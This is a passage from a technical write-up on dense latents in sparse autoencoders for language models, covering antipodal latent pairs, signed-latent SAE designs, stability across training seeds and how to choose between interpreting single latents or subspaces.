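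- In layers 5 to 23, the counts are stable at every threshold.
- In the last two layers, they rise.

An early-layer latent with a density of 0.12 may count as "dense" only by chance in one training run. Latents well above the threshold are safer to rely on.

The rise at the end matters because the ablation experiment used layer 25. In the Gemma Scope SAE for that layer, 21 dense latents promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. They make up 20% of its dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. These letter latents are dense only in the final layer. The latents that seem to mark a different idea in each text are in the middle layers, where the experiment has not been run. The result is therefore only suggestive for a dense latent from layer 12, and ideally the ablation would be repeated there.

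Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by latents with densities above 0.2 and found that they overlap substantially throughout the middle layers, 10 to 22. Subspaces spanned by randomly chosen non-dense latents are almost perpendicular from one layer to the next. Each layer has its own SAE, so separate training runs found much the same dense subspace, which would be surprising if its directions were arbitrary. However, each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a constant or a high-variance direction would also carry over.

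### Random models and synthetic data

An experimenter can also replace the trained model with a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In another control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, with fresh random noise. Explanation scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones, while scores for the noise control were near chance.

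They were testing explanation scores, but the same models would make good controls for density. A dense latent that appears even with noise as input can't depend on what the text says, although it might track position. If similar latents appear with random weights and real text, but not with noise, they probably reflect statistics of language that pass through an untrained network. If they appear only in the trained model, the model has learned something that produces them.

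Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers". Very few single tokens are common enough to make a latent dense, which hints that random models might produce few dense latents. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers. But the measure uses only the passages on which a latent is most active, so it could miss a latent that responds strongly to one word and weakly to a third of all tokens.

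Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder vectors at random values and trained everything else. They used Gemma 2 2B, including layer 12, which has some candidates for context-dependent latents. Their baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. If an SAE with fixed random decoder vectors had as many dense latents as an ordinary one, density would be weak evidence that a latent's direction matters to the model.

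With synthetic data, the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and even the most frequent feature could be present on only about 6% of samples. Any dense latent in an SAE trained on this data would therefore have to be an artifact or a mixture of features. The four kinds of SAE they tested recovered the most frequent features far better than the others, and three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of all features. This suggests that if a language model has dense features, SAEs are likely to find them.

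*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) may be the best available benchmark for testing the ablation method itself. It has 16,384 synthetic features, some of them present on as many as 40% of samples. The features have realistic correlations and are arranged in a hierarchy, so some can occur only when a broader one does. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features slightly less well. This fits earlier evidence that SAEs merge correlated features.

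An experimenter could run the ablation twice, first on this data unchanged and then on a version where each feature is active in at most 5% of samples and the features are more strongly correlated. Any dense latents in the second run would have to come from merging features or from training. If removing their subspace also stopped new dense latents from forming, the result in Gemma 2 2B would not be evidence that the model's dense latents are single dense features.

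## Reading antipodal pairs: one signed direction or two features

Most dense latents have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. The two might represent the positive and negative sides of one quantity, or they might be separate features that happen to lie on the same line. Settling this before interpreting either latent helps, because if they do represent one signed quantity, the passages that activate one latent would show only half of its range.

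### Why one line can need two latents

Suppose the activations vary along a unit vector $d$, and the coefficient $c$ on a given token can have either sign. A latent can add its decoder vector to the reconstruction but can't subtract it, because its activation is never negative. The SAE therefore needs two latents:

$$c\,d = \max(c, 0)\,d + \max(-c, 0)\,(-d)$$

If $c = -3$, the latent for $d$ is off and the latent for $-d$ has an activation of 3. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this splitting occurs because ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs do not allow negative activations.

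The two latents should rarely fire together. If their encoder vectors are exactly opposite, their pre-activations are $t + b_1$ and $-t + b_2$, where $t$ depends on the token and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their biases. These add up to $b_1 + b_2$, so they can't both be positive unless that sum is positive. A JumpReLU threshold raises the sum required for both to fire. This fits the report in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that most dense latents have an opposite partner that never fires at the same time.

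Latents that split $c$ by sign are dense only when $c$ is seldom close to zero. The zero point of $c$ depends on the SAE's decoder bias, a fixed vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. If the bias supplies the mean activation, $c$ measures the deviation from that mean, and most tokens deviate at least a little. The table shows how often the latents would fire if $c$ followed a normal distribution.

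| Firing starts at this distance from the mean | Density of each latent | Share of tokens with one of the two active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The first three rows cover most of the range in which researchers have found dense latents. In the last row, neither latent counts as dense, although the direction is in use on 13% of tokens. Applying a threshold of 0.1 to single latents can therefore miss directions that are in use on more than 10% of tokens.

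An SAE could also represent the line with one latent by moving the zero point to the lowest value of $c$. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses a solvable model of data that vary along a single direction to explain dense antipodal pairs as a consequence of the training objective, which penalises the total size of the activations. Suppose $c$ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often. With the zero point at −2, one latent has activations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2, and it fires on 80% of tokens. With the zero point at 0, two latents each fire on 40% of tokens and their combined activation averages 1.2, so the objective favours the pair.

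The zero point that minimizes this objective is close to the median of $c$, so neither latent of a pair fires on more than half of the tokens. But if the feature is sparse, with $c$ equal to 0 on, say, 90% of tokens and 5 on the rest, the median is the lowest value of $c$ and a second latent would never fire.

The argument is weaker for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which limit the number of active latents rather than the size of their activations. In the example with five values, both solutions use 0.8 latents per token on average. A pair has an advantage only if many tokens lie near the middle, where the SAE can leave both latents off with little loss of accuracy.

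So we should expect an antipodal pair from any quantity that varies on most tokens, whatever it means. But two separate features can also produce one. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, four independent features at 80% sparsity settled into two opposite pairs. Plotting the activations along the line, before the SAE applies its thresholds, can help distinguish the two cases. A single broad hump suggests one signed quantity, while a peak at zero with a separate lobe on each side suggests two features that seldom occur together. This is a rough guide, because overlap with other features will blur the lobes.

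### Pairs that lie along the SAE's bias

Some of the latents that Sun and colleagues found to fire very often in Gemma 2 2B lie along the SAE's decoder bias. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes the similarity of dense latents to the bias as "uniquely high".

Such latents may supply a constant, the part of the mean $\mu$ that the bias has not learned. If so, one latent of a pair would fire on almost every token and its partner on almost none.

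A varying signal can lie along the bias too. If activations all pointed the same way and differed only in length, each would be $s\mu$, with $s$ averaging 1, and its deviation from the mean would be

$$s\mu - \mu = (s - 1)\,\mu$$

One latent would then fire on tokens whose residual-stream vectors are longer than average, and its partner on tokens whose vectors are shorter. Because Sun and colleagues plotted the absolute value of the cosine, both members of such a pair would appear in the same group. To distinguish the two cases, one can check whether both latents are dense, then correlate the difference between their activations with the length of the residual-stream vector. A real pair may combine the two effects. Nobody seems to have published this check.

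### Measuring how opposite two latents are

To find pairs systematically, Sun and colleagues defined an antipodality score for each latent $i$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\!\big(w^{\text{enc}}_i, w^{\text{enc}}_j\big)\cdot\cos\!\big(w^{\text{dec}}_i, w^{\text{dec}}_j\big)$$

The latent's score is the highest product of encoder cosine similarity and decoder cosine similarity between it and any other latent in the SAE. If both cosines are −0.95, the product is about 0.90. If the decoder vectors are opposite but the encoder vectors are perpendicular, the product is 0. The two latents would then write along the same line but respond to different things, so they wouldn't be halves of one signed coefficient.

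Two near-duplicates would also have a high score, because 0.95 × 0.95 is also 0.90. Sun and colleagues ruled this out by plotting the encoder and decoder similarities that were largest in absolute value for each latent. Scores near 1 occurred only when both similarities were close to −1. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because two random vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Even the best of 16,000 random partners would score far below 0.1.

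Density and antipodality were strongly correlated. Most dense latents, particularly those with a density above 0.3, had antipodality scores above 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK SAEs for layer 11 of GPT-2 small and layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and in a JumpReLU SAE for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B. The trend is therefore not specific to one model or one kind of SAE, though both models are small.

The letter latents in Gemma's final layer, which promote or suppress tokens with a certain first letter, are an exception, with a wide range of scores. Most of the dense examples that Sun and colleagues list have densities between 0.11 and 0.16. This is compatible with the median argument, since a signal that stays at its baseline on 85% of tokens and moves only one way from it needs just one latent. The dense transcoder features that Chen and Batson examined are another exception, since they don't form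 antipodal pairs.

The natural next step for a high-scoring latent is to combine it with its partner into one signed variable. If the decoder vectors have unit length, the signed coefficient is the first latent's activation minus the second's. If the two latents have densities of 0.30 and 0.25 and never fire on the same token, the combined variable is nonzero on 55% of tokens. A high score doesn't guarantee that each latent is the other's best match, so that should be checked too.

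### Sparse autoencoders with signed latents

If pairs exist only because latents can't be negative, an SAE with signed latents shouldn't need them. Zhu and colleagues proposed such an SAE, AbsTopK. It computes the same inputs to the latents as a TopK SAE but keeps the $K$ values that are largest in size, with their signs:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } |u_i| \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

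In the small example from the first section, the five latents had inputs of 2.00, 2.98, 0.14, 0.22 and −2.72. TopK with $K = 2$ kept the first two. AbsTopK would keep 2.98 and −2.72, and with these vectors the squared error would rise from 0.02 to about 4.4. An AbsTopK SAE therefore has to learn different vectors. It can also select any latent whose input is strongly negative, even if that latent's feature has no natural opposite.

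Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. In one example, a single AbsTopK latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity and did better on most benchmark tasks. Zhu and colleagues also steered the models toward safer responses to harmful requests. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the safety score rose from 19.0 to 70.2 with AbsTopK and to 69.8 with TopK. These gains were similar, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell less with AbsTopK (from 52.2% to 51.3%) than with TopK (to 49.1%).

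These comparisons gave all the SAEs the same number of latents, which favours AbsTopK because each of its latents covers two directions. Even so, AbsTopK doesn't always reconstruct better. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that switching from TopK to AbsTopK cut reconstruction error by 30% to 40% on synthetic data but increased it in both real models tested, possibly because of differences in training. AbsTopK did produce the most stable dictionaries in both models.

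Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, made the comparison fairer by giving the SAE with signed latents half as many latents as its rival. Their design replaces the fixed number $K$ with learned thresholds. Each latent computes the projection of the activation on its own decoder vector, after subtracting the decoder bias:

$$t_i = d_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}})$$

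A gate then rescales and shifts this projection to $\pi_i = \alpha_i t_i + \beta_i$ and decides whether the latent is on. In the version they recommend, with one threshold $\theta_i$ and one gain $g_i$ for both signs, the activation is

$$a_i = \begin{cases} \max(g_i t_i + m_i,\, 0) & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i \\ -\max(-g_i t_i + m_i,\, 0) & \text{if } \pi_i < -\theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

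where $m_i$ is a learned offset. They call this rule Bi-Jump-ReLU. With a threshold of 1, a gain of 1 and no offsets or rescaling, projections of 2.3, −0.4 and −1.7 become 2.3, 0 and −1.7. The threshold decides which values survive but doesn't shrink them.

An experiment on synthetic data with 128 signed directions confirmed why sign splitting occurs. An ordinary Gated SAE with 128 latents largely failed to capture the negative side of the directions and had a reconstruction error of 0.0130. With 256 latents, its error fell to 0.00996. The Sign-Aware Gated SAE reached the same error with 128 latents.

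On real activations, Wieciech and colleagues compared a Sign-Aware Gated SAE with 16,384 latents to an ordinary Gated SAE with 32,768. The activations came from three sites (the feed-forward layer's output, the attention layer's output and the residual stream) in each of two models, Pythia 1B and SmolLM3 3B. With L0 at 64, the variance explained by the Sign-Aware SAE ranged from 0.8 percentage points lower than the ordinary SAE's to 2.2 points higher. Its share of dead latents was 35 to 82 points lower.

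Little of this gain is likely to come from merging dense pairs. The Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25 has about 105 dense latents out of 16,384, so merging all of them into signed latents would free at most 52 latents, or 0.3% of the dictionary. This estimate fits the residual-stream results, where signed latents changed the explained variance by at most 0.2 points when both SAEs had 16,384 latents. The share of dead latents fell slightly in Pythia and rose by 10 points in SmolLM3.

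A signed activation rule also doesn't guarantee one latent per pair. In toy data with 16 opposite pairs in two dimensions, the Sign-Aware Gated SAE represented pairs cleanly with single latents when only one pair was active at a time, but did so for fewer than 5% of pairs when two or more were active. A language model's activations also contain many features at once, although in far more dimensions.

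Where merging an antipodal pair into one signed latent works, it reduces the number of dense latents but doesn't make the underlying signal sparser. Two latents with densities of 0.3 become one with a density of up to 0.6. To test this, one could train TopK and AbsTopK SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and check whether each dense pair in the TopK SAE matches a single, even denser latent in the AbsTopK SAE.

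### Whether the two ends have opposite meanings

Opposite directions don't necessarily have opposite meanings. The case for signed latents usually relies on examples where they do, such as male and female, or pressure that is too high or too low. Wieciech and colleagues used a blinded audit to test whether opposite directions have opposite meanings.

They sampled 150 latents that used both signs, 25 from each of the six combinations of model and site. The sample covered a range of firing rates, balance between the two signs and calibration quality. For each side of a latent, they collected 12 passages: eight with the strongest activations and four random active ones. They highlighted the active token in each passage and included up to 31 tokens on either side of it. They removed the activation values and any labels.

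Two language models judged the passages independently, each in its own random order and with the two sides sometimes swapped. Each model first described each side, then classified the relation between them as a coherent opposition, the same domain without opposition, unrelated content, or unclear.

The audit's controls included 30 items that combined sides from different latents at random, 30 signed latents from AbsTopK, and 30 near-antipodal pairs of ordinary latents from a Gated SAE. Another 12 items split passages from the same side of one latent into two sets, to test how often the judges recognised content that belonged together. Ten calibration items had known answers, and both judges correctly labelled the four that had a clear opposition.

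The judges found a coherent opposition in only 2 of the 135 signed latents on which they reached a consensus, or 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 4.7%. They found none in the random combinations, and the difference was not significant. The most common verdict was that the two sides were unrelated:

| Items | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a Sign-Aware Gated latent | 64% |
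| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Near-antipodal pair in a Gated SAE | 63% |
| Random combination of sides | 65% |

One of the rare exceptions, in the residual stream of Pythia 1B, separated concrete or countable plural nouns from abstract ones. Both judges described this contrast independently.

The verdicts are noisy, with a Cohen's kappa between the judges of 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The judges recognised a relation in only 75% of the items split from a single side, so some "unrelated" verdicts are probably wrong. The figure for Gated pairs comes from at most 30 pairs, which gives it a margin of error of about 17 points. Both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable in only 36% of the signed latents, and a judge that can't describe either end can't recognise an opposition between them. The audit is therefore better evidence that nameable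 oppositions are rare than that the two ends are unrelated.

The low rate makes sense given how the SAEs learn. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and nothing in it favours pairs with opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues calculated what it costs to place two equally common, mutually exclusive features on one signed latent. If the cosine between their directions is $c$ (zero or negative), the best shared direction loses a fraction

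$$\frac{1 + c}{2}$$

of their squared length. Exactly opposite features lose nothing, features with a cosine of −0.5 lose a quarter, and perpendicular features lose half. An SAE that is short of latents may accept such a loss. This could explain why all the AbsTopK latents in the residual stream of both models fired often enough on each side for Wieciech and colleagues to calibrate them. It is unlikely that every one of those latents represents a concept with a natural opposite.

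The calculation doesn't explain the ordinary Gated pairs, because the two latents in each pair can point in any direction. If they end up nearly opposite, the model's activations are probably the reason. But the audit suggests that people shouldn't expect to name one latent by taking the opposite of the other's meaning.

### Pushing the activations in both directions

Two ends can lack opposite names and still have opposite effects. Wieciech and colleagues tested this by changing one latent's contribution while leaving the rest of the activation alone:

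$$x' = x + (a^* - a_i)\,d_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the latent's actual activation and $a^*$ is the target value. They used seven target values, from strongly negative to strongly positive for that latent, on 12 new passages each. For the two extremes, they recorded how the log-probability of every next token changed and calculated the correlation between the two sets of changes. The sign-consistency score is minus that correlation, so it is 1 if each extreme suppresses the tokens that the other promotes, in proportion.

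The 146 evaluated signed latents scored 0.83 on average. In the residual stream, the averages were 0.96 for Pythia 1B and 0.80 for SmolLM3 3B. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Random directions of matched size scored between −0.35 and −0.49, so pushing either way along one tended to change the predictions similarly.

The random control matters because a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances, so small enough pushes forward and backward along *any* direction should have opposite effects. The negative scores show that these pushes were not automatically that small. The high scores of the signed latents are therefore informative, although they measure the direction's effect on one prediction at a time and don't reveal what the direction means.

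Near-antipodal Gated pairs behaved much like the random directions, scoring between −0.38 and −0.71 when the experimenters drove the two latents in opposition. The experimenters conclude that such a pair does not implement a single axis.

This conclusion may not extend to dense pairs. If two decoder vectors are exactly opposite, increasing one latent moves the activation in the opposite direction from increasing the other, just as raising and lowering a single signed latent would. Any difference in the results must come from the sizes of the pushes or from the vectors not being exactly opposite. At a cosine of −0.95, the part of the second vector perpendicular to the first has 31% of the second vector's length, and pairs with weaker cosines have a larger perpendicular part. Many dense pairs in Gemma 2 2B have an antipodality score above 0.9, which requires both cosines to be below −0.9. Running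 the same intervention on these pairs, with pushes of equal size, would show whether the perpendicular parts matter.

### Unrelated content or content set by the text

The audit and the interventions also covered a different population from the dense pairs at issue here. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64 has an average density of about 0.004, which is 25 times lower than the threshold for a dense latent. Wieciech and colleagues sampled their signed latents across the range of firing rates and chose the Gated pairs for their cosines, so neither group was selected for density. For the reasons given above, dense pairs are more likely than these to be halves of one continuous quantity.

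The audit also pooled passages from different documents. If one end of a pair marked each document's main topic and the other a side topic, the pooled passages would look to a judge like two polysemantic mixtures, as in the earlier example of the newsletter, the recipe and the court report. The 63% figure for Gated pairs therefore doesn't separate unrelated content from content that depends on the text. The audit's windows were at most 63 tokens long, often too short to show a document's main topic. Longer passages would only partly help, because the judge would still be comparing different documents.

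A better audit for dense pairs would show the judge examples of both ends from the same document and repeat this for many documents. If the pair has a fixed meaning, descriptions from one document should predict which end is active in the next. If its meaning depends on context, the judge should find a clear contrast within each document, but the contrast should vary between documents, with the two ends sharing only a general role such as main topic and side topic. The baseline would again be a random direction in the same documents. This comparison is realistic because in some of Gemma 2 2B's middle-layer pairs, the active latent often switches when the text changes topic.

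## Choosing between single latents and the subspace they span

Merging an antipodal pair gives one signed coefficient along one line, but that line may have no meaning of its own. When several dense directions are active on the same tokens, an SAE can represent them almost equally well using other axes in the same subspace. The axes it learns may then depend on its random initialization.

### Two sets of axes for one plane

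Suppose a model represents a token's position in its sentence, $s$, along one unit vector and its position in its paragraph, $p$, along a perpendicular one, with both positions measured from their averages. An SAE could learn either these two axes or the rotated axes $u = (0.8,\ 0.6)$ and $v = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$.

| Token | $s$ | $p$ | Coefficient on $u$ | Coefficient on $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in sentence, late in paragraph | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
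| Early in sentence, late in paragraph | −2 | 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Late in sentence, early in paragraph | 1 | −2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Early in sentence, early in paragraph | −1 | −1 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

Both sets of axes reconstruct every token exactly. Each axis needs an antipodal pair, so each set needs four latents, two of which are active on each token. But no latent on the rotated axes has a clean label. If $s$ and $p$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the coefficient on $u$ has a correlation of 0.8 with sentence position and 0.6 with paragraph position. Paragraph position can still be recovered, since $0.6u + 0.8v$ equals $p$, but none of the rotated latents points along that direction.

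A rotated latent can also look context-dependent. In a text with short sentences and long paragraphs, $u$ would mostly track position in the paragraph. In a text where every paragraph is a single sentence, it would track position in both the sentence and the paragraph. A label based on one of these texts would fail in the other, even though both signals have fixed meanings.

As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, sparsity is what normally breaks this symmetry. How much it helps depends on how often each signal is absent. If each of two independent signals is present on a share $q$ of tokens, the correct axes need $2q$ active latents per token on average. Rotated axes need both coefficients whenever either signal is present, which comes to

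$$2\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) = 2q\,(2-q)$$

The rotated axes therefore increase the sparsity penalty by a fraction $1 - q$, where $q$ is the fraction of tokens on which each signal is present. The increase is 99% for signals present on 1% of tokens, 10% for signals present on 90%, and zero for signals that are always present, such as position.

You can't infer $q$ from a latent's density. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens might represent a signal that is absent from the other 80%, and then sparsity strongly favours the correct axis. Or it might represent one half of a signal that varies on every token, with the SAE ignoring small values. If two such signals follow normal distributions with equal variance, all rotations give the same error and the same number of active latents.

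An L1 penalty, which also depends on the size of activations, can even be lower on the wrong axes. If $s$ and $p$ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the total activation averages 1 on the correct axes and 0.94 on axes rotated by 45 degrees. In a related result, Dorrell derives that under L1 training, two features that are never off at the same time are unstable if their directions are positively aligned.

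Something like this may happen in Gemma 2 2B, where latents that track the distance from the last full stop are hard to tell apart from latents that track the distance from the last newline. Sun and colleagues suggest that the SAE has learned combinations of the two signals. But the two distances are correlated in ordinary text, so even latents perfectly aligned with the individual signals would be hard to tell apart by this measure.

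### What comes back under another seed

If the axes are arbitrary, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn the same subspace but different latents. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports this pattern for dense latents. The subspace is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but the similarity across seeds, like the overlap between layers, could come from a constant or a high-variance direction.

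Latents in general are also unstable, but for partly different reasons. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. This gave the 30% for Llama 3 8B mentioned earlier, but the figure varies between SAEs. Two SAEs with 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Agreement fell as they added latents or raised *K*, and rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match rate of 93.3% for an SAE with only 15 latents.

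It also provides little information about dense latents, because they make up a tiny part of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents were the least likely to have counterparts in other runs, while the most frequent often had one in all eight. But the chance of a match did not always rise with firing frequency, and many unmatched latents fired more often than the average matched one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. Latents that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did. The unstable latents also spanned a subspace that recurred across seeds, but they were mostly rare latents for word fragments and punctuation, so this finding supports the dense result only by analogy.

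An SAE can decompose even a single direction in several ways. It can rebuild the vector (1, 0) with one latent along it, or with two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 0.83, because their second coordinates cancel. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this on a large scale in models where a few extremely large values put most of the variance along the first principal component. TopK doesn't penalize large activations, so each run rebuilt that component from a different set of latents. In GPT-2, only 6.4% of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions had a match in another run.

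When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty, the figure rose to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But the number of latents partly aligned with the component also rose, from 65 to 1,307. The runs had converged on a way of dividing up the direction, not on a single latent for it. So agreement between seeds can arise because the training objective favors certain axes, and it doesn't establish that the model uses them.

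In the same study, latents recurred much more consistently in Gemma 2 2B. About 87% of its 50 most important latents had a match in another run, and two latents closely aligned with the first principal component recurred every time. These two are probably the antipodal pair that Sun and colleagues found along that component. This doesn't contradict the workshop result, because importance is not the same as density. But anyone studying a particular dense latent should test whether it recurs instead of assuming that it won't.

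The usual threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for this test. Two antipodal pairs in a plane point in four directions, 90 degrees apart, so any other direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which means a cosine of at least 0.707. Every rotation of the position example would therefore count as a match. The problem shrinks with more dimensions. In a 50-dimensional subspace, a randomly rotated latent's best match would typically have a cosine of about 0.35.

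### Principal angles between layers

Comparing subspaces requires a measure that ignores the choice of axes, and principal angles provide one. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until one subspace runs out of dimensions. Two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first angle is 0, and their second is the angle at which they cross. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the angles are

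$$\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $Q_A^{\top}Q_B$. In the position example, both angles between the plane of $s$ and $p$ and the plane of $u$ and $v$ are 0, although each rotated axis is 37 degrees away from the nearest original one.

Sun and colleagues used the median of these angles to measure the overlap between layers of Gemma 2 2B described earlier. The middle layers are one of three clusters:

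- Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace.
- Layers 10 to 22 share another.
- The last few layers differ sharply from all the earlier ones, at the point where latents for first letters and for the model's certainty become common.

With a density threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the same clusters appeared but the overlap was weaker. A low median still allows up to half of the directions to differ, and it doesn't show that any single latent persists from one layer to the next.

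Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, so some of the overlap between layers might come from shared starting vectors. The comparison with random non-dense latents wouldn't reveal this, because Sun and colleagues drew those latents separately in each layer. If shared starting vectors were the main cause, latents with the same index number should tend to become dense in neighbouring layers. No index number appears twice among the 22 latents in the 11 context-dependent pairs that Sun and colleagues list for layers 12 to 17. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model's activations explain most of the overlap.

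Based on the clusters, the subspace spanned by dense latents at layer 12 is probably also available at layer 14 or 18, but a finding about dense latents at layer 3 may not apply to layer 12.

### Features without natural axes

The position example has a correct pair of axes that the SAE might miss, but other features may have no correct axes. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it doesn't decompose into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. A standard example is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither coordinate means much without the other.

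One way to apply the definition to a dense subspace is to look for a rotation that makes the coefficients independent. If one exists, its axes are better candidates for interpretation than the latents; otherwise, the latents may together form a single feature. This check fails when the coefficients follow a joint normal distribution, because every rotation of equally scaled coefficients then has the same distribution.

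In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two ways an SAE can represent such a feature. A small group of latents can span its whole subspace and fire together on every value, or many latents can each cover a small range of values, such as one latent for Wednesday. Only the first arrangement would tend to produce dense latents, and only for a feature present in much of the text. Because several bases can span the same subspace, Bhalla and colleagues expect different seeds to produce different but equally valid latents. They also argue that steering along a single latent can push the activations off the curve where the feature's values lie, which would make the latent's effect seem erratic.

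Another response is to change the SAE so that it learns the same latents in every training run. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs produce nearly the same decoder vectors and activations, apart from order and sign. Its main theorem guarantees this when reconstruction error is low, when latents that are active on similar tokens have nearly perpendicular decoder vectors, and when latents occur in enough different combinations. In particular, for every latent there must be pairs of tokens that share only that latent.

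Dense latents make such pairs scarce. If 100 latents each fired independently on 20% of tokens, then for any given latent, fewer than 2% of token pairs would share none of the other 99. The theorem only requires that such pairs exist, so dense latents don't invalidate it unless they are always active. But they leave little data to determine the axes.

The experiments also give little reason yet to expect a solution for dense latents. They measured the overlap between two runs as the share of latents active in either run that were active in both. On synthetic data in which each feature was present on about 1% of samples, a design with signed latents, a penalty on overlapping decoder vectors and a more powerful encoder raised this share from 11% to 99.7%. On Pythia 160M, the same design reached 38%, compared with 40% for an ordinary TopK SAE and 63% for signed latents alone. The paper attributes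 the full design's poor result to training difficulties. Dense signals in the real activations could be another cause, and breaking down the results by density would test this.

### Deciding when to interpret the subspace

A practical test needs two numbers for each dense latent. The first is its best cosine with any latent in another run. The second is the share of its decoder vector $d$ that lies in the other run's dense subspace:

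$$r^2 = \lVert Q_B^{\top} d \rVert^2$$

where $d$ has unit length and $Q_B$ holds perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace. A rotated latent has a low best cosine and a high $r^2$. For a random direction in Gemma 2 2B and a 50-dimensional subspace, $r^2$ would be about 0.02. The procedure below combines the published methods. Its thresholds are suggestions, not established standards.

1. Merge antipodal pairs into signed coefficients and plot each one. A sharp peak at zero means that the signal is often absent, so sparsity has probably fixed its axis. A broad hump means that the axis is in doubt if other dense directions vary on the same tokens.

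2. Train at least three more SAEs on the same data, changing only the seed. The published Gemma Scope SAEs can't replace these runs, since they share a seed.

3. Compute the best cosine and $r^2$ for each run, and check that matched latents also fire on the same tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or perpendicular decoder vectors and proportional activations.

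4. Use the results to choose what to interpret:

| Best cosine in other runs | $r^2$ | What to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9, with similar activations | Any | The single latent |
| Below 0.7 | Above 0.9 | The subspace |
| Below 0.7 | Near the random level | Neither, until there is other evidence that the direction is real |
| Anything else | | Both, with any label for the single latent treated as provisional |

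5. If the answer is the subspace, look for a smaller part of it. When three latents in the other run account for nearly all of $d$, the ambiguity may be confined to three dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by which ones tend to fire together or exclude each other, because similar decoder vectors alone can miss a group.

6. Test the group as a unit. Predict a property such as paragraph position from all of its coefficients together, and ablate or steer the whole group instead of one latent. Fit the prediction on some texts and score it on others, and compare it with random subspaces of the same size and similar variance. Fifty coefficients can predict many properties of a text even when the subspace has no special connection to them.

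## Testing for a fixed property of the text

A dense latent, or a group of them that recurs across seeds, may have a meaning that a person can state without knowing what the text is about. To test this, an experimenter chooses a property that a computer can measure on every token and checks how well it predicts the latent's activity across many unrelated texts. So far, position and word class have best predicted the activity of dense latents.

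### Position in the text

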